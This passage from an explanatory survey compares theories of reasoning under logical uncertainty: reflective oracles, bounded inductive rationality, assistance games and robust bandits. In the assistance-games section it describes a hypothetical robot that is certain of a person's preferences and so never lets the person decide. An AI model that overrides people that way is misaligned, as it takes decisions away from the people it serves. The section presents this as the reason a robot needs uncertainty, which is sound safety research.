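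Wyeth and colleagues apply these oracles to the grain of truth problem in game theory. A Bayesian player will learn to predict the other players if its initial beliefs give some probability to the strategies they use. This is hard to arrange when everyone's strategy is a best response to beliefs about everyone else, but it is possible for some small sets of strategies. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best response is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs can include the other's real strategy. With a reflective oracle, the researchers built a set that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the set.

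No computer can implement the oracle exactly. A program can approximate its answers more and more closely, but nobody can tell how close the approximation is at any moment. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents using reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Reflective oracles therefore solve much of the problem of self-reference but still assume logical omniscience.

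*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to learning among many agents, using the idea of embedded agency from Demski and Garrabrant. Its agents use Bayes' theorem to learn to predict both their own actions and what they will observe. When such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. These agents are part of the world they reason about and are uncertain about their own behaviour, yet their reasoning is Bayesian throughout. So an embedded agent needs a theory of logical belief because its computing power is limited, not merely because it reasons about itself.

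### Learning which promises to believe

Oesterheld and colleagues address both self-reference and limited computing by giving up beliefs about logical sentences. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, and in each one it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions.

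- Its estimates must not be higher than its actual rewards, on average and in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short, in total, of what the hypothesis promised.

The second condition solves the five-and-ten problem if the agent faces it repeatedly. One hypothesis always recommends taking the ten and predicts a reward of ten dollars. This prediction is correct in every test, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be at least ten dollars, and by the first condition the agent must earn at least that much on average. It therefore takes the ten almost every time. The same reasoning leads it to take the sure 50 cents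 over the self-defeating offer. The agent never has to calculate what it would have earned from an action it did not take.

The agent also learns to bet on remote binary digits of pi. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a bet that pays a dollar if a digit is 1, with a new and much more remote digit each time. If it cannot predict the digits better than chance, it learns to take the bet when the sure payment is below 50 cents and to refuse it when the payment is above 50 cents.

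One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction among the hypotheses for each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid, and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so that it can eventually afford another test. For example, the ith hypothesis might get 1/(n · i²) in round n. Each hypothesis then receives an unlimited amount over time, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

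The three theories make very different assumptions about computing power.

| Theory | What it provides | Programs it takes into account | Computing power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Probabilities for logical sentences | Traders that run in polynomial time | An ordinary computer, with no stated limit on running time |
| Reflective oracles | Probabilities for what programs will output | All programs that can use the oracle | More than any computer has |
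| Bounded inductive rationality | Choices and estimated rewards | Hypotheses that run within a chosen time limit | Slightly more time than the hypotheses have |

In bounded inductive rationality, the agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses are allowed. Its time limit is theirs multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that, apart from trivial cases, the same time limit is not enough.

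Like logical induction, the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. It also covers only the reward for the current decision, and the agent's estimates need not be coherent even in the limit. When two of these agents play each other, they can settle into any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. They can therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theory does not predict that they will.

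### A theory of belief that makes no decisions

Oesterheld and colleagues report that using a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected utility fails, for reasons Garrabrant described in 2017, because it is difficult to evaluate actions the agent does not take. Acting at random occasionally would help, but they do not think a theory of rationality should require it. This objection does not contradict any of the three premises, but it shows that a theory of logical belief, even if embedded agents need one, is not enough for them to choose actions. Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction as only a first step towards models of rational behaviour for agents that must reason about themselves.

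Russell and Subramanian's theory of bounded optimality conflicts with the third premise, since a bounded-optimal program need not contain any probabilities. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, they also said they believed but could not prove that simple designs that would choose perfectly with unlimited time may be poor starting points for agents with limited time. Demski and Garrabrant defend theories that nobody can run by comparing them to abstract models in computer science, which can explain something important about the programs people do run. Oesterheld and colleagues object that a designer looking for the best program may run into the same paradoxes of self-reference.

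### Whether approximate Bayesian updating is enough

Many practitioners accept that exact Bayesian reasoning is infeasible and use approximations. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give this answer to the objection that Bayesian updating is NP-hard. They study assistance games, in which a robot tries to help a person whose preferences it must learn. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or let the person decide. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain of their preferences, letting the person decide is never its best option. The robot therefore needs to represent its uncertainty, and Benavoli and colleagues show that several approximate methods do this better than a model with no uncertainty.

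In this reply, Benavoli and colleagues accept the premises but deny that the conclusion matters in practice. The reply is convincing for problems like theirs, where the modeller has chosen a manageable family of possible preferences, which is the exception Demski and Garrabrant allowed. But being better than no uncertainty is a low standard, and meeting it does not establish how much to trust an approximation that has not finished running. They also leave open how an agent should keep updating its beliefs when its description of the possible states of the world may change.

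### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Learning theory offers a different foundation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider an agent that repeatedly chooses among options and sees the results. A standard learner assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the environment completely. This assumption fails if the environment contains agents as powerful as the learner, perhaps running similar code. In Kosoy and Pathak's model, each hypothesis describes the environment only partly, and an adversary decides the rest. For example, a hypothesis might fix the average of two quantities without specifying either one.

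The learner has to do nearly as well as someone who knew the correct hypothesis but could not foresee the adversary's choices. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time method for hypotheses that are linear constraints on the average outcomes. Its total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as √T, so 100 times as many rounds reduce the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. They also proved that several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard.

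They require a definite rate of improvement because a learner can appear fast by postponing its long calculations. If it waits until it has collected enough data, even an exponentially long calculation takes only polynomial time relative to the amount of data. A guarantee that the learner will eventually do well therefore means little, and logical inductors have no definite rate of improvement.

This approach also denies the third premise, because a hypothesis can leave an uncomputed result open instead of giving it a probability. But it makes the agent too cautious. If a hypothesis leaves a digit of pi completely open, the agent values a bet on that digit at its worst possible payoff, which is zero. A reasoner that gives each possible value of the digit a probability of 10% can do better. Kosoy's optimal estimators can supply such probabilities, but they need a distribution over questions.

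Wyeth and colleagues write that they have solved the grain of truth problem in full using reflective oracles. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge the progress but still describe the problem as open, because they want a general and natural set of strategies that includes its own learner. Part of what is missing is a broad set of this kind that a computer could use.

### What others have taken up

Of these theories, bounded inductive rationality draws most clearly on logical induction. It keeps the idea of programs that compete with limited money, but applies it to choices instead of sentences. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build their agents from logical inductors that sometimes act at random, and ask whether a stronger version of their conditions would make the agent's beliefs coherent in the limit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* proposes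 two other improvements to logical induction: estimates of how much computing it needs, and upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do. With a theory that had both, researchers could predict the results of some machine learning experiments without running them.

Researchers outside agent foundations have taken up the problem more readily than they have logical induction. The Google team used reflective oracles to build its embedded agents. In philosophy, Mercier and colleagues reached a similar problem through Hilary Putnam's 1950s work on inductive logic. Putnam wanted a system that could express scientific hypotheses and give probabilities people could use. He compared such a system to the design of a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues cite Hacking, Garber and recent work on computable Bayesian reasoning, but not logical induction.

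Their proof that no computable probabilities can respect all the theorems of arithmetic does not involve embedded agents. Anyone who wants computable probabilities for general mathematical claims faces the same difficulty, even if they are outside the world they are studying. Mercier and colleagues also answer the defence that statisticians routinely rely on long-run guarantees. They reply that statisticians can usually say how quickly their estimates improve with more data, and that sensible scientists trust those estimates only when the improvement is fast enough.
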